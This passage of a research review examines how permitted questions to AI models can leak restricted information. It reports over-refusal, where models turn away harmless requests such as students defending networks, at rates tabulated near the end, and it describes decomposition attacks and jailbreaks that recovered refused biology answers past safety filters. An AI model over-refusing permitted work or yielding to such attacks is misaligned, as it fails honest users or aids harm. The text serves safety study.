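A developer who can't control what each reply leaks might limit the number of questions instead. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, connect the two. If one reply can reveal at most I bits about some target on average, and the asker will accept a probability δ of being wrong, they state that she needs at least

N ≥ log₂(1/δ) / I

questions. Halving the leak per reply doubles the minimum. Greater accuracy is cheap by comparison, since cutting the error from 10 percent to 1 percent also only doubles it.

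This formula fails for the warehouse. A yes-or-no reply can carry at most 1 bit, so by the formula an employee who accepts a 10 percent error should need at least 3.3 questions, which means four, but she was certain after three. The theorem is supposed to cover any finite list of candidates, so the general statement cannot be right when replies are always accurate.

Their separate formula for a list of K candidates does hold:

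N ≥ [(1 − δ) × log₂K − 1] / I.

For eight towns and a 10 percent error, this formula gives 1.7, so the asker needs at least two questions. Kaneko and Baldwin derive the simple formula from it only for large enough K, which at a 10 percent error means at least 28 candidates. The simple formula makes most sense when each reply is an unreliable hint and the asker has to collect many to be surer. Their proof that an asker can come close to the minimum assumes this kind of noise, because it requires every possible reply to have some chance of appearing whichever answer is true.

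They also assume that the target stays the same throughout and that the model's randomness is independent of the target and of earlier exchanges. The K-candidate formula also requires that, once the target is fixed, the replies are independent draws from a single distribution. Replies to questions about ports, railways and floods don't meet that condition. Replies to the same question about ports, asked three times, would meet it, but the employee asking would still have four towns left. The result therefore gives a minimum number of questions and doesn't predict how many a given person will need.

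The experiments support a narrower claim than the title suggests. Kaneko and Baldwin tested seven language models and counted the attempts that automated methods needed to extract hidden instructions, recover text that a model had been trained to forget, or obtain a forbidden output. When the methods adapted to earlier replies, the number of attempts fell in inverse proportion to the estimated leak, from about a thousand when only the answer was visible to a few dozen when the model's reasoning was visible too. Methods that used a fixed set of questions showed no such pattern. But in all three tasks, success meant getting the model to output a particular text or kind of text, which is the security adversary's aim. *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* is closer to the warehouse case. It reports that harmless questions alone can reveal facts about a hidden document, and that asking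 more of them works better.

The practical difficulty for a developer is the size of I. In the game of twenty questions, each answer is a yes or a no, so twenty answers can separate about a million possibilities. An assistant replies in paragraphs, so if the employee asks what this kind of warehouse needs, a single helpful reply could mention the port, the rail link and the dry ground, and leak all 3 bits at once. Capping the number of questions does little unless something also limits how much each reply contains.

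### Whether better models reveal more

The results so far concern one model at a time. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how the risk changes as models improve. In its setting, someone asks a model k permitted questions in separate conversations, then combines the replies. The paper's harmless example is a robotics project split into questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration.

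They compare two probabilities. One is the chance that the combined result is forbidden when the replies come from the actual model. The other is the same chance when the replies come from an ideal model that has learned the patterns in its training data perfectly. The two can differ by at most

√(k × Δ / 2),

where Δ is the actual model's excess loss, a measure of how far its replies to permitted questions depart from the ideal model's. With three questions and Δ = 0.02, the difference is at most 0.17. If the ideal model's replies would combine into a forbidden result half the time, the actual model's replies would do so between 33 and 67 percent of the time. Larger models usually have a smaller Δ, which forces their risk closer to the ideal model's.

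Liao and colleagues caution that the theorem doesn't imply that risk must rise with model size. If the training data lack the ingredients of a forbidden result, improving the model brings its risk closer to a low value. But if the data contain those ingredients, a developer can't rely on imprecise answers to individual questions for protection as its models improve.

The bound is also loose for replies of realistic length, because Δ covers the whole reply. If a model's excess loss were only 0.01 per word, a 200-word reply would have Δ = 2, and three such replies would give a limit of 1.7. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the theorem would provide no information. A developer may also train a model to depart from the ideal on purpose, for example by refusing more often, which raises Δ and loosens the bound.

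### What a developer would have to know

A researcher needs much less to apply the leakage formula than a developer would need to establish the censorship guarantee for a public assistant. Measuring leakage requires one question, its correct answer and one asker whose beliefs are known before and after. Glukhov and colleagues get all three by giving multiple-choice questions to a language model and reading the probability it assigns to each option.

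The developer must first list the forbidden questions and the forbidden answers to each. The retailer has one question with eight possible answers. If the secret were how to bake a baguette, the forbidden answers would include every text that could teach someone to bake one, and the developer would have to specify how much an asker believes in each. The list protects only what is on it, and adding an entry can lower the limit on what honest users learn but never raise it.

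The developer must also describe what askers already know. The guarantee of differential privacy holds whatever the attacker knows, but working out the actual risk still requires assumptions about that knowledge. *Beyond the Worst Case* (2025), a study of attacks on data that differential privacy protects, finds that the absolute risk depends heavily on the attacker's chance of success beforehand. The definition of information censorship itself includes assumptions about what askers know, so if the retailer forgets the employee who knows the code name, its guarantee doesn't cover her.

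The answer rate also has to allow for the question that would leak the most. Suppose only town A has a deep-water port, and someone could ask whether the new warehouse needs one. A yes would raise an employee's chance of knowing the town from one in eight to certainty, leaking 3 bits. To stay within 0.1 bits, the system would have to answer one question in thirty instead of one in ten, even if nobody ever asked about deep water. If the retailer overlooked this question and kept answering one time in ten, it would leak 0.3 bits whenever an employee asked it, three times the promised limit. The worst question is hard to identify for an assistant that accepts any text, but the theorem about randomised response assumes that the worst leakage is known.

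A developer could use estimates for typical questions and askers instead of the worst case. That would probably make the assistant usable again, but it would give up the guarantee, and the people the developer worries about are unlikely to be typical.

Even with all this information, the framework would measure knowledge rather than harm, which may come earlier or later. Suppose the employee wants to buy land before the retailer does and can afford a plot in each of two towns. After two replies, she has learned 1 bit out of 3 and already knows enough to buy in the right place. The third reply leaks the most information, but it only lets her buy one plot instead of two.

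The mismatch is larger for a skill. If a reply reveals which of four equally likely oven temperatures is right for a baguette, it leaks 2 bits to a novice and to a pastry cook alike. The cook, who lacked only the temperature, can now make the loaf, but the novice still can't.

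## Controlled experiments: what permitted answers add to ability

The theory doesn't establish how much restricted information real assistants leak or what anyone can do with that information. Researchers have studied these questions with two kinds of experiment. In one, a small AI model acts as the asker and takes an exam with help from a larger model. In the other, untrained people attempt practical work, some with AI models and some without. Help from a model has raised exam scores a great deal but has improved practical results much less.

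### Exams about things near the hazard

Publishing a test of dangerous knowledge risks teaching that knowledge, so Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, asked about things near the hazard instead. WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a standard set of several thousand questions for comparing models. The questions are multiple-choice, with four options each, and cover biology, chemistry and computer security. Academics and consultants wrote them, at least two experts from different organisations checked each one, and the team removed sensitive material. Li and colleagues describe what remains as precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge.

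A baking version of the exam would leave out the baguette recipe and ask what yeast does, how bakers make brioche and why they steam an oven. A model that fails probably can't help anyone with the recipe. But a model that passes may not be able to help either, because, as Li and colleagues point out, it may lack the reasoning ability to combine the pieces in the right order.

WMDP consists largely of prerequisite questions, so we should expect a model that refuses only requests for a harmful outcome to answer them. Brown and colleagues found that two safety-trained models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered more than 99.9 percent of them. This makes WMDP a poor test of what indirect asking adds, because the models already answer its questions when asked directly.

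Tests made of openly harmful requests have the opposite fault, because the requests are too easy to answer. Brown and colleagues tried a simple jailbreak on the chemical, biological and cybercrime requests in HarmBench, a popular set of this kind. Most of the models they tested, including fairly weak ones, scored above 80 percent. Someone who already had a weak model without safeguards would gain little by getting the same answers from a strong one.

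To measure uplift, an experimenter needs questions that a weak model fails, that a guarded model refuses, and that a strong model could answer if it did not refuse.

### Leakage past a filter

Glukhov and colleagues ran their experiment before anyone had collected such questions. They kept the WMDP biology and chemistry questions that Llama-Guard, a separate safety filter, classified as unsafe, which left 35 in biology and 64 in chemistry. The same filter then screened all inputs to and outputs from the model under test, Llama-3.1-70B. The model might well have answered the questions, but the filter would have blocked them if asked directly.

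A much smaller model asked the large model questions other than the forbidden one and used the replies to choose among the four options. Glukhov and colleagues calculated the leakage from the change in the probabilities the small model gave those options. For comparison, they had the same small model use PAIR, an automated jailbreak that tries to get the forbidden question itself past the filter so that the large model answers it. They ran both methods with each of two small models, Mistral-7B, which had no safety training, and Llama-3.1-8B, which had some.

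| Small model | Subject | Leakage from permitted answers | Leakage from the jailbreak | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Biology | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.034 |
| Mistral-7B | Chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.317 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Biology | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.0055 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.0004 |

Permitted answers leaked more in all four comparisons. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good. All the gaps except the one in chemistry with Mistral-7B are statistically significant by the usual standard of 0.05. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as that one about a third of the time.

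The leakage scores are hard to interpret on their own, because Glukhov and colleagues don't give the base of their logarithms. If someone starts by guessing among four options and ends up certain of the right one, the score is 2 with base 2 and about 1.4 with natural logarithms. The highest average in the table is therefore between half and two-thirds of the score for that result.

Glukhov and colleagues suggest that the jailbreak did worse because it needs a single message that both gets past the filter and gets a clear answer, and these aims conflict when the question is forbidden. With permitted questions, each reply can contribute something even if the filter blocks others.

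The experiment has two weaknesses. First, the score compares the small model's belief before and after the whole procedure, so some of the gain may come from the small model's own reasoning. Second, Brown and colleagues object that strong models answer WMDP questions when asked.

The filter blocked these questions, and permitted answers provided a way around it. But a real asker could have used an assistant without such a filter.

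### From 4,800 questions to 50

Brown and colleagues set out to build the missing exam. They had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rewrite WMDP questions into harder and more harmful ones, which gave them 4,800 candidates. They then applied three filters:

- Several strong models that readily answer harmful questions had to agree on the answer, which left 4,042 questions.
- Safety-trained Claude models had to refuse the question, which left 1,227.
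- Weaker models without safeguards had to get it wrong in at least four of five attempts, which left 50 questions in biology and a few in computer security.

The starting figure is different in an appendix, where three rounds add up to 7,500 candidates. By either count, only about one in a hundred survived.

The last filter removed about 96 percent of the questions that the Claude models had refused. If the weaker models had guessed at random among four options on each attempt, they would have failed at least four out of five attempts on 63 percent of the questions, and the filter would have kept most of them. So the weaker models could usually find the right option, whether from knowledge or from clues in the wording. For most of these questions, Claude's refusal withheld little from anyone who could run a weaker model at home.

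### What the guarded models gave up

Brown and colleagues used the remaining 50 biology questions to test seven strong models. A weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, again served as the asker and combined the replies. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so a model that refuses everything scores zero, while random guessing would score about 25 percent. The last column below gives results for an existing version of the method and an improved one.

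| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Permitted sub-answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 45.3%, 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6%, 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 52.8%, 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0%, 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 68.4%, 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3%, 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0%, 81.2% |

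GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused nearly every direct question, but permitted sub-answers recovered roughly half the exam from each model. The best jailbreak recovered as much from Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the sub-answers did, but less than 19 percent from GPT-5. OpenAI had evidently made GPT-5 much harder to jailbreak, but this did little to prevent recovery through sub-answers.

Jailbreaks drew more information from Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini than indirect asking did. Both models also answered most of the questions when asked directly.

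The models also refused many of the smaller questions. GPT-5 answered 48.3 percent of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0 percent, but these answers were still enough for about half the exam.

### How much of the gain is uplift

The rise from 1.3 to 50.6 percent overstates GPT-5's contribution. The direct score was low because GPT-5 refused, and an asker who is refused can still guess. The baseline for uplift is therefore the weak model working alone. Qwen2.5-7B scored between about 28 and 33 percent when it wrote the smaller questions, answered them and combined the answers itself, so GPT-5's replies added around 20 percentage points, or ten of the 50 questions.

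Brown and colleagues tested whether splitting a question helps in itself, using the original WMDP questions, which the strong model answers freely. Going through smaller questions produced lower scores than asking directly, because the process loses some information and the weak model can make mistakes when it combines the answers. Splitting is useful only when the strong model refuses the direct question, so the gain on refused questions must come from what the strong model supplies.

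This control used easier questions than the main test, so on its own it can't rule out that splitting helps with hard ones. Qwen2.5-7B's unaided attempts at the hard questions largely address this limitation, because their accuracy stayed close to chance.

The uplift also depends heavily on which model the asker already has. Brown and colleagues repeated the test with larger open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can download and run. Qwen2.5-72B scored 68 percent when asked directly, well above the smaller Qwen model's score with GPT-5's help. With GPT-5's sub-answers, it scored 78 percent. Qwen3-235B scored 73 percent with or without GPT-5's sub-answers, but 85 percent with sub-answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

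An asker who could run Qwen2.5-72B would have had little reason to use GPT-5 for these questions. Guarded models could still do harm, because the larger open models might be unable to answer harder questions. But the 20-point gap is between two particular models in 2025, and developers would have to measure it again, with harder questions, whenever either kind of model improves.

The uplift was smaller in computer security, where Brown and colleagues had only 15 questions. They say this is partly because the models refused fewer of those questions to begin with.

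### An answer key set by agreement

The exam has only fifty questions, so the choice of questions could easily shift a score near 50 percent by 7 points in either direction. With GPT-5, sub-answers scored 32 points higher than the best jailbreak, a gap far too large for chance in the choice of questions to explain. The difference for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was less than one point, which is too small to show that either method works better.

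The answer key is a bigger worry. Brown and colleagues treated an answer as correct if DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 all chose it. If all three made the same mistake, the key is wrong and correct answers are marked wrong. GPT-4.1 had also written the questions, and using Qwen3 to set the key may have raised the large Qwen3 model's score in the later test.

Models that do well on other biology exams also do well on this one. Across ten models, the rank correlation was 0.94, where 1 would mean an identical ranking, compared with 0.11 for WMDP's biology questions. This is some evidence that the answer key is sound and the exam measures real knowledge, but it is weaker than it looks because strong models would also tend to agree with a key set by other strong models.

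The multiple-choice format also limits what the experiment can show. Each exam question gives the asker a closed list of four options, much like the warehouse employee's eight towns. A few general facts may be enough to eliminate three options, but someone without the options would have to come up with the answer themselves. The experiment is therefore good evidence about narrowing but much weaker evidence about assembly.

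Brown and colleagues suggest that a weak model can be a cheap but imperfect substitute for a non-expert. But a model cannot perform physical tasks, so researchers have had to recruit people to test practical skills.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had almost no laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

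Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks, including measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping cells alive and assembling pieces of DNA. Together the tasks modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to find out how to do the work and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

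The trial tested general help from AI models, not indirect asking. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that developers use to block dangerous exchanges, and participants didn't have to limit themselves to harmless-looking questions. The results still suggest a rough upper limit on what indirect asking can add, because a novice who can get only permitted answers from a model should gain no more, on average, than one who can ask the same model anything.

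The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI models did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). A difference of one person is not evidence that the models helped or hindered.

The trial isn't good evidence of no effect either, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The forecasts that Hong and colleagues cite were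 12 percent without models and 27 percent with them.

The results on partial progress look more favorable to the models. In the cell task, 68.8 percent of the participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models was ahead on 21. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly describes a positive trend that wasn't statistically significant.

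Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. At the bottom of that range, AI help would have lowered novices' success rate by about a quarter, and at the top it would have more than doubled it. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main measure, which they had registered in advance. The upper end of the range is the most useful result because it makes a fivefold or tenfold gain unlikely for novices like these with models of that period.

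The participants' experience helps explain why the gain was modest. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants who used the models most didn't do better in the cell task than those who used them least. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but their requests were correct about as often as the other group's.

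### The same generation of models at a desk

Novices did far better with AI models than without them on tasks done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people with little biology experience eight sets of problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had results from experts working without models on four of the sets, and novices with models beat those experts on three.

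The models came from roughly the same period as those in the laboratory trial, so better models can't explain the difference. Part of the difference arises because a fourfold improvement is possible only when people without help do badly. In the laboratory trial, 55 percent of participants without models succeeded at the cell task, so even a perfect success rate among those with models would have been only 1.8 times as high.

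The study's results also rest on fewer people than its headline figure suggests. Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice work, alternating between the two conditions, and another 47 did the programming tasks. Some participants had experience testing language models. However, the models alone often outscored the novices who used them, so people with more practice might have got better results from the same models.

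Zhang and colleagues didn't test indirect questions separately, but 89.6 percent of their participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. This fits what Brown and colleagues found with WMDP. When the useful information is general, most people never get a refusal that they would need indirect questions to get past.

No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published by early October 2026. Los Alamos National Laboratory ran an earlier pilot with ten employees and an OpenAI model, and found a small advantage that could easily have been due to chance. Anthropic reported a 2026 test in which biologists with doctorates wrote better plans with its models than with the internet alone, though evaluators judged none of the plans fully workable. That test involved experts and written work, so we can't infer from it whether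 newer models would have helped Active Site's novices.

### From a right answer to a finished task

Before the laboratory trial began, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). It was still unclear whether a novice could use that knowledge in the laboratory.

Practical skill is the most familiar obstacle. An exam can test whether someone knows that dough should feel elastic, but not whether they can recognise the feeling. Hong and colleagues suggest that video conveys such things better than text, which would explain YouTube's popularity. But skill wasn't the whole problem. More than half of the participants without AI models succeeded at the cell task, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. In the DNA task, many mistakes came from the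 models' wrong answers, which better models could correct even if participants' practical skill stayed the same.

Getting materials is another obstacle, most of which the trial removed by having Active Site supply an equipped laboratory and a stock of everything the participants needed. Someone working alone would have to find and buy all this, and may face controls unrelated to AI, such as the screening of synthetic DNA orders that Li and colleagues mention.

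Someone also has to integrate the parts. The laboratory trial simplified some of the tasks and kept them separate, so a participant could fail one and still attempt another. In a complete project, each step depends on the result of the one before. If a baker has an 80 percent chance of getting each of five steps right, and the steps are independent, only about a third of the loaves will turn out well. People can try again, and the trial's participants had unlimited attempts. Feedback from a failed loaf can also correct a model's wrong answer, which doesn't happen in an exam.

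Because of these gaps, the laboratory trial in Cambridge doesn't refute Brown and colleagues. They showed that refusing to answer a question doesn't always keep the asker from getting the answer, and the trial didn't test that. The scores Brown and colleagues reported also don't predict what novices would achieve in a laboratory, since half the answers in the GPT-5 test were still wrong and a novice wouldn't know which ones. A trained worker who lacked one fact could be in a very different position from the trial's participants.

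A trial that connected the two findings would need three groups. The task could be harmless, such as baking baguettes. One group could use only the internet, another could also ask a model that refuses to give the recipe but answers general questions about bread, and a third could ask the same model without restrictions. Comparing the first two groups would show how much the permitted answers add to ability, and comparing the last two would show how much more ability the refusal prevents.

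None of the trials described here had that middle group, and adding it would require many participants for difficult tasks. If 5 percent of people finished with the internet alone and permitted answers doubled that to 10 percent, researchers would need about 430 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. For an easier task, in which permitted answers raised success from 30 to 45 percent, they would need about 160 in each.

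## Classifier tests: why one general answer is hard to judge

An asker can combine only the answers an assistant gives, so a developer might try to judge each question more strictly. Developers often do this with a classifier, which scores how likely a request or reply is to be harmful. But when the question is about a prerequisite, most of the facts that determine the harm are missing from the text.

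### What a single question leaves out

Suppose the retailer's assistant sends every question to a human or automated reviewer that sees nothing else. To judge the reply about flood zones, the reviewer would need to know what the asker already knows, because the same reply reveals more to someone who has narrowed the list.

The reviewer would also need to know what else she will ask. When she asks about ports on Monday, she has not yet asked the questions that will make the reply useful. If she stops asking on Tuesday, the retailer has lost very little.

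Finally, the reviewer would need to know why she wants the answer. She could give a reason, but anyone can make one up. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 requests to AI models from a competition in which American students defend computer networks against professional attackers. Defenders have to understand attacks, so they use much of the same vocabulary as attackers. The models refused 21.8 percent of requests in which students mentioned their authorised role, and 11.6 percent of the others. Removing those statements from the same requests lowered the refusal rate, so the statements seem to explain part of the gap. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to associate claims of permission with jailbreaks. It is reasonable to give an unverifiable claim little weight, but in this study honest claims made refusal more likely.

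### Four criteria and a ship's captain

A reviewer without these facts can still estimate how severe the worst outcome would be, how specific the reply is, how easily the asker could find the same information elsewhere, and what share of the people who ask have honest reasons.

Recent tests of AI models use versions of these criteria. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, sort biology questions mainly by severity. They would have models refuse a narrow set of questions from all ordinary users, answer a wider set about dual-use research for verified scientists, and always answer the rest, including general questions about risky subjects. They also rate each question for detail and practicality.

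*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) sets five conditions for a request that any well-designed model should refuse. The subject must be officially recognised as high-risk, and the request must aim to increase something harmful, ask for a procedure, have no defensive or medical framing, and be specific enough for independent reviewers to agree on refusing it. A prerequisite question need not mention a harmful aim or ask for a procedure, so it will usually fail several of these conditions, and a model that refused only requests meeting all five would answer it.

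The criteria can also conflict. Suppose this kind of warehouse needs a port with 12 metres of water, which only town A has, and someone asks the assistant how deep the water must be. The answer is one exact figure that the retailer has never published. If it revealed the town, land prices there would rise and cost the retailer 2 million. Severity, specificity and availability all favour a refusal. But nearly everyone who asks is the captain of a ship that supplies an existing warehouse, and a refusal means each captain has to make a phone call, which costs about 50.

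The assistant should refuse or answer the same question, word for word, depending on how many askers are after the land. If one in 1,000 is, then 1,000 refusals cost the captains about 50,000 and save the retailer 2 million, so the assistant should refuse. If only one in 100,000 is, then 100,000 refusals cost the captains about 5 million and save the retailer 2 million, so it should answer. The break-even point is about one in 40,000, or about one in 20,000 if half the land buyers could have got the figure from a harbour pilot instead.

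If the loss were a thousand times larger, the break-even point would be one dishonest asker in 40 million, and almost no question on the subject would get an answer. The calculation should therefore include the chance that this particular reply determines whether a dishonest asker succeeds. The reply about depth is enough to identify the town, but for most general facts that chance is small and its exact size is unknown.

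Developers have more control over the share of honest askers, because they can check who is asking. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) argue in *BioSecBench-Refusal* that no single level of refusal is correct, and that an assistant open to everyone needs a different standard from a service for verified scientists.

### A detector tested on single questions

Brown and colleagues measured how well a classifier can recognise one piece of a harmful project. They used Llama-Guard-3-8B, a version of the filter in Glukhov and colleagues' experiment, to score jailbreaks and the smaller questions that a weak model produced by splitting up an exam question. The results below are AUCs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

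| Classifier | Smaller questions | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| After extra training | 0.76 | 0.89 |

Brown and colleagues did the extra training on a fifth of the prompts, which the same weak model had generated in the same way as the rest. A real defender would seldom have training data so similar to the questions it must classify, so 0.76 is a favourable figure for this classifier. Even then, it would rank a random harmless question as more harmful than a random harmful one about a quarter of the time.

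The meaning of these figures depends on the labels. Brown and colleagues labelled each smaller question by its source rather than its content. It counted as harmful if it came from their own exam, whose questions Claude models had refused, and as harmless if it came from WMDP, whose questions strong models answer. In baking terms, "What does yeast do?" would be harmful if it came from a question about the forbidden baguette and harmless if it came from a question about brioche. It would be sensible for a classifier to give both copies the same score, but it could then do no better than chance on that pair.

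Some of the classifier's errors may be unavoidable for any reviewer who sees one question at a time. Its AUC of 0.60 does not mean that it often mistook dangerous text for safe text. Brown and colleagues also found that splitting a task into more parts made each question look more like the harmless ones.

The harmless labels are also open to doubt, because a model may answer a question for reasons unrelated to whether the question is safe. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares how two small models respond to WMDP questions in multiple-choice form and as open questions. They refused almost none of the multiple-choice versions, even when they refused the open versions most of the time. Format cannot fully explain Brown and colleagues' labels, since the Claude models did refuse the multiple-choice questions in the harder exam. But some of the WMDP questions labelled harmless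 might have been refused in another form.

The test may also underestimate how well a classifier would perform in real use. Both groups of questions concerned sensitive science, but an assistant's ordinary traffic includes requests for poems and holiday plans, which are much easier to distinguish from virology.

### Alarming words and hidden hazards

Wintermute and colleagues tested whether current safeguards respond to the hazard in a task or to its wording. Fourteen experts helped write 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks with a hazard concealed in attached data. The team ran them on 16 combinations of a model and the software around it. The combinations refused between 7 and 74 percent of the routine tasks and between 1 and 62 percent of the tasks with hidden hazards. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than tasks with hidden hazards.

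Combinations that refused more of the hazardous tasks also refused more of the routine ones, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the safeguards were reacting mainly to surface wording. They had designed the tasks to separate wording from danger, giving many routine tasks alarming vocabulary and keeping it out of the hazardous ones. Because of this design, the results don't measure how often the safeguards confuse real researchers with attackers.

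Most refusals came from the provider's filter before the model had begun to reason. GPT-5.5 and the Grok models did slightly better when the team asked them to assess a task instead of carrying it out, correctly refusing between 14.5 and 19.6 percent of the hidden hazards, compared with 13 percent when they were given the task itself. This comparison rests on few cases because the filters blocked so many requests. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports a more encouraging result: several leading models refused every attempt at a task whose wording concealed its purpose. In both studies, though, a careful reader could find evidence of the hazard in the task. A question about yeast contains no such evidence, so thinking about it for longer would not help a model.

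Human experts might judge general questions better, but these benchmarks don't measure that. Marshall and colleagues had 15 specialists write prompts, reviewed the prompts in three rounds and kept only those that were approved by consensus. This makes the test of models cleaner, but it tends to remove the borderline questions on which experts would disagree.

### One correct flag in 1,670

Even a much better detector would work poorly because harmful projects are rare. Suppose an assistant receives 10 million requests, of which 100 belong to a harmful project. A detector that catches 60 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones would flag 60 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones.

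| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the harmful project | 100 | 60 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | 99,999 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 100,059 |

Only 60 of the 100,059 flags are correct, or about one in 1,670. At a minute per flag, a person would need about 1,670 hours to check them all, most of a working year, and would have no more information about each question than the detector had. If the assistant instead refused every flagged request, it would block 60 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones, and the other 40 harmful requests would still get through.

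Catching more of the harmful requests barely raises the share of flags that are correct. If a detector caught all 100 with the same false-positive rate, about one in 1,000 flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct at the original 60 percent detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about six in a million.

These invented figures are also better than what Brown and colleagues measured. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 60 percent of harmful requests at a 1 percent false-positive rate has an AUC of about 0.97. Under the same assumption, a detector with the 0.76 AUC of their trained detector would catch only about 9 percent at that false-positive rate, and about one flag in 11,000 would be correct.

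A second detector could recheck the flagged requests, but it would need other evidence, such as the account's earlier requests, to add much, because two detectors given the same short question will tend to make the same mistakes. If the second detector had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, 36 harmful and about 1,000 harmless requests would remain, which is few enough for people to review. About one flag in 29 would then be correct.

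### When the answer is already public

Some people would let the assistant answer general questions without these checks because the answers are already public. They argue that if an asker could find the same fact in a library, the assistant's reply gives no uplift, and a refusal only inconveniences honest people.

There is good evidence that people refused by one company's model can often get an answer from another's. Marshall and colleagues asked 52 models 398 questions that they think models should not answer for ordinary users. The least guarded, DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 379 of them. The researchers counted any reply that contained the requested content as an answer, even if it was inaccurate, so some of the 379 answers may not have been useful.

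The reply to this argument is that finding a fact is only part of the work. A novice baker can find thousands of baguette recipes, many of them contradictory. An assistant can pick one that suits her oven, explain why dough needs longer to rise in a cold kitchen, and notice that she has doubled the salt. The information is all in print, but without the assistant she might spend weeks working out which parts apply to her.

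The experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports this reply, because the novices without AI models also had the internet and still did far worse. In the laboratory trial, however, the models' wrong answers gave novices extra errors to find.

The work an assistant saves therefore depends on how well it selects and checks. Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026), in *onepot-Bench 0*, tested this with unpublished results from their company's chemistry laboratory. Leading models were good at working out basic properties of molecules, but none did significantly better than chance at choosing which of two catalysts had made a reaction work, on the 95 pairs tested. For seven of eight reaction types, a simple statistical model was also better than they were at predicting whether a reaction would succeed, though it had been trained on the company's own data. An asker would save little work by relying on a model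 for choices like these.

The public-availability argument is strongest for a single fact that the asker already knows to look for, such as whether warehouses need a port. It is weaker if the employee gives the assistant her eight towns and asks which would best suit a warehouse of this kind. Every fact in the answer might be public, but the assistant would be ruling out towns for her.

The reply also applies to honest askers. If selection and explanation save a harmful asker weeks of work, they can save honest askers the same weeks, so a refusal takes more of their time than a trip to the library would.

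### How often models refuse harmless requests

Over-refusal rates vary widely between models and between tests. The rates below come from studies published in 2026, but the security study tested models from 2024.

| Field | Source | Harmless requests | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Marshall and colleagues | Ordinary biology and general questions about risky subjects | Under 2% for most models; 23.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
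| Biology | Weidener and colleagues | Design tasks involving ordinary human proteins | 20.0% overall; 0% to 91.5% by model |
| Chemistry | Wang and colleagues | How to make benign molecules | 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5; 26% to 39% for Claude Fable 5; 92% to 96% for Muse Spark 1.1 |
| Security | Campbell and colleagues | Students defending networks | 12.2% overall; 6.6% to 19.5% by model |

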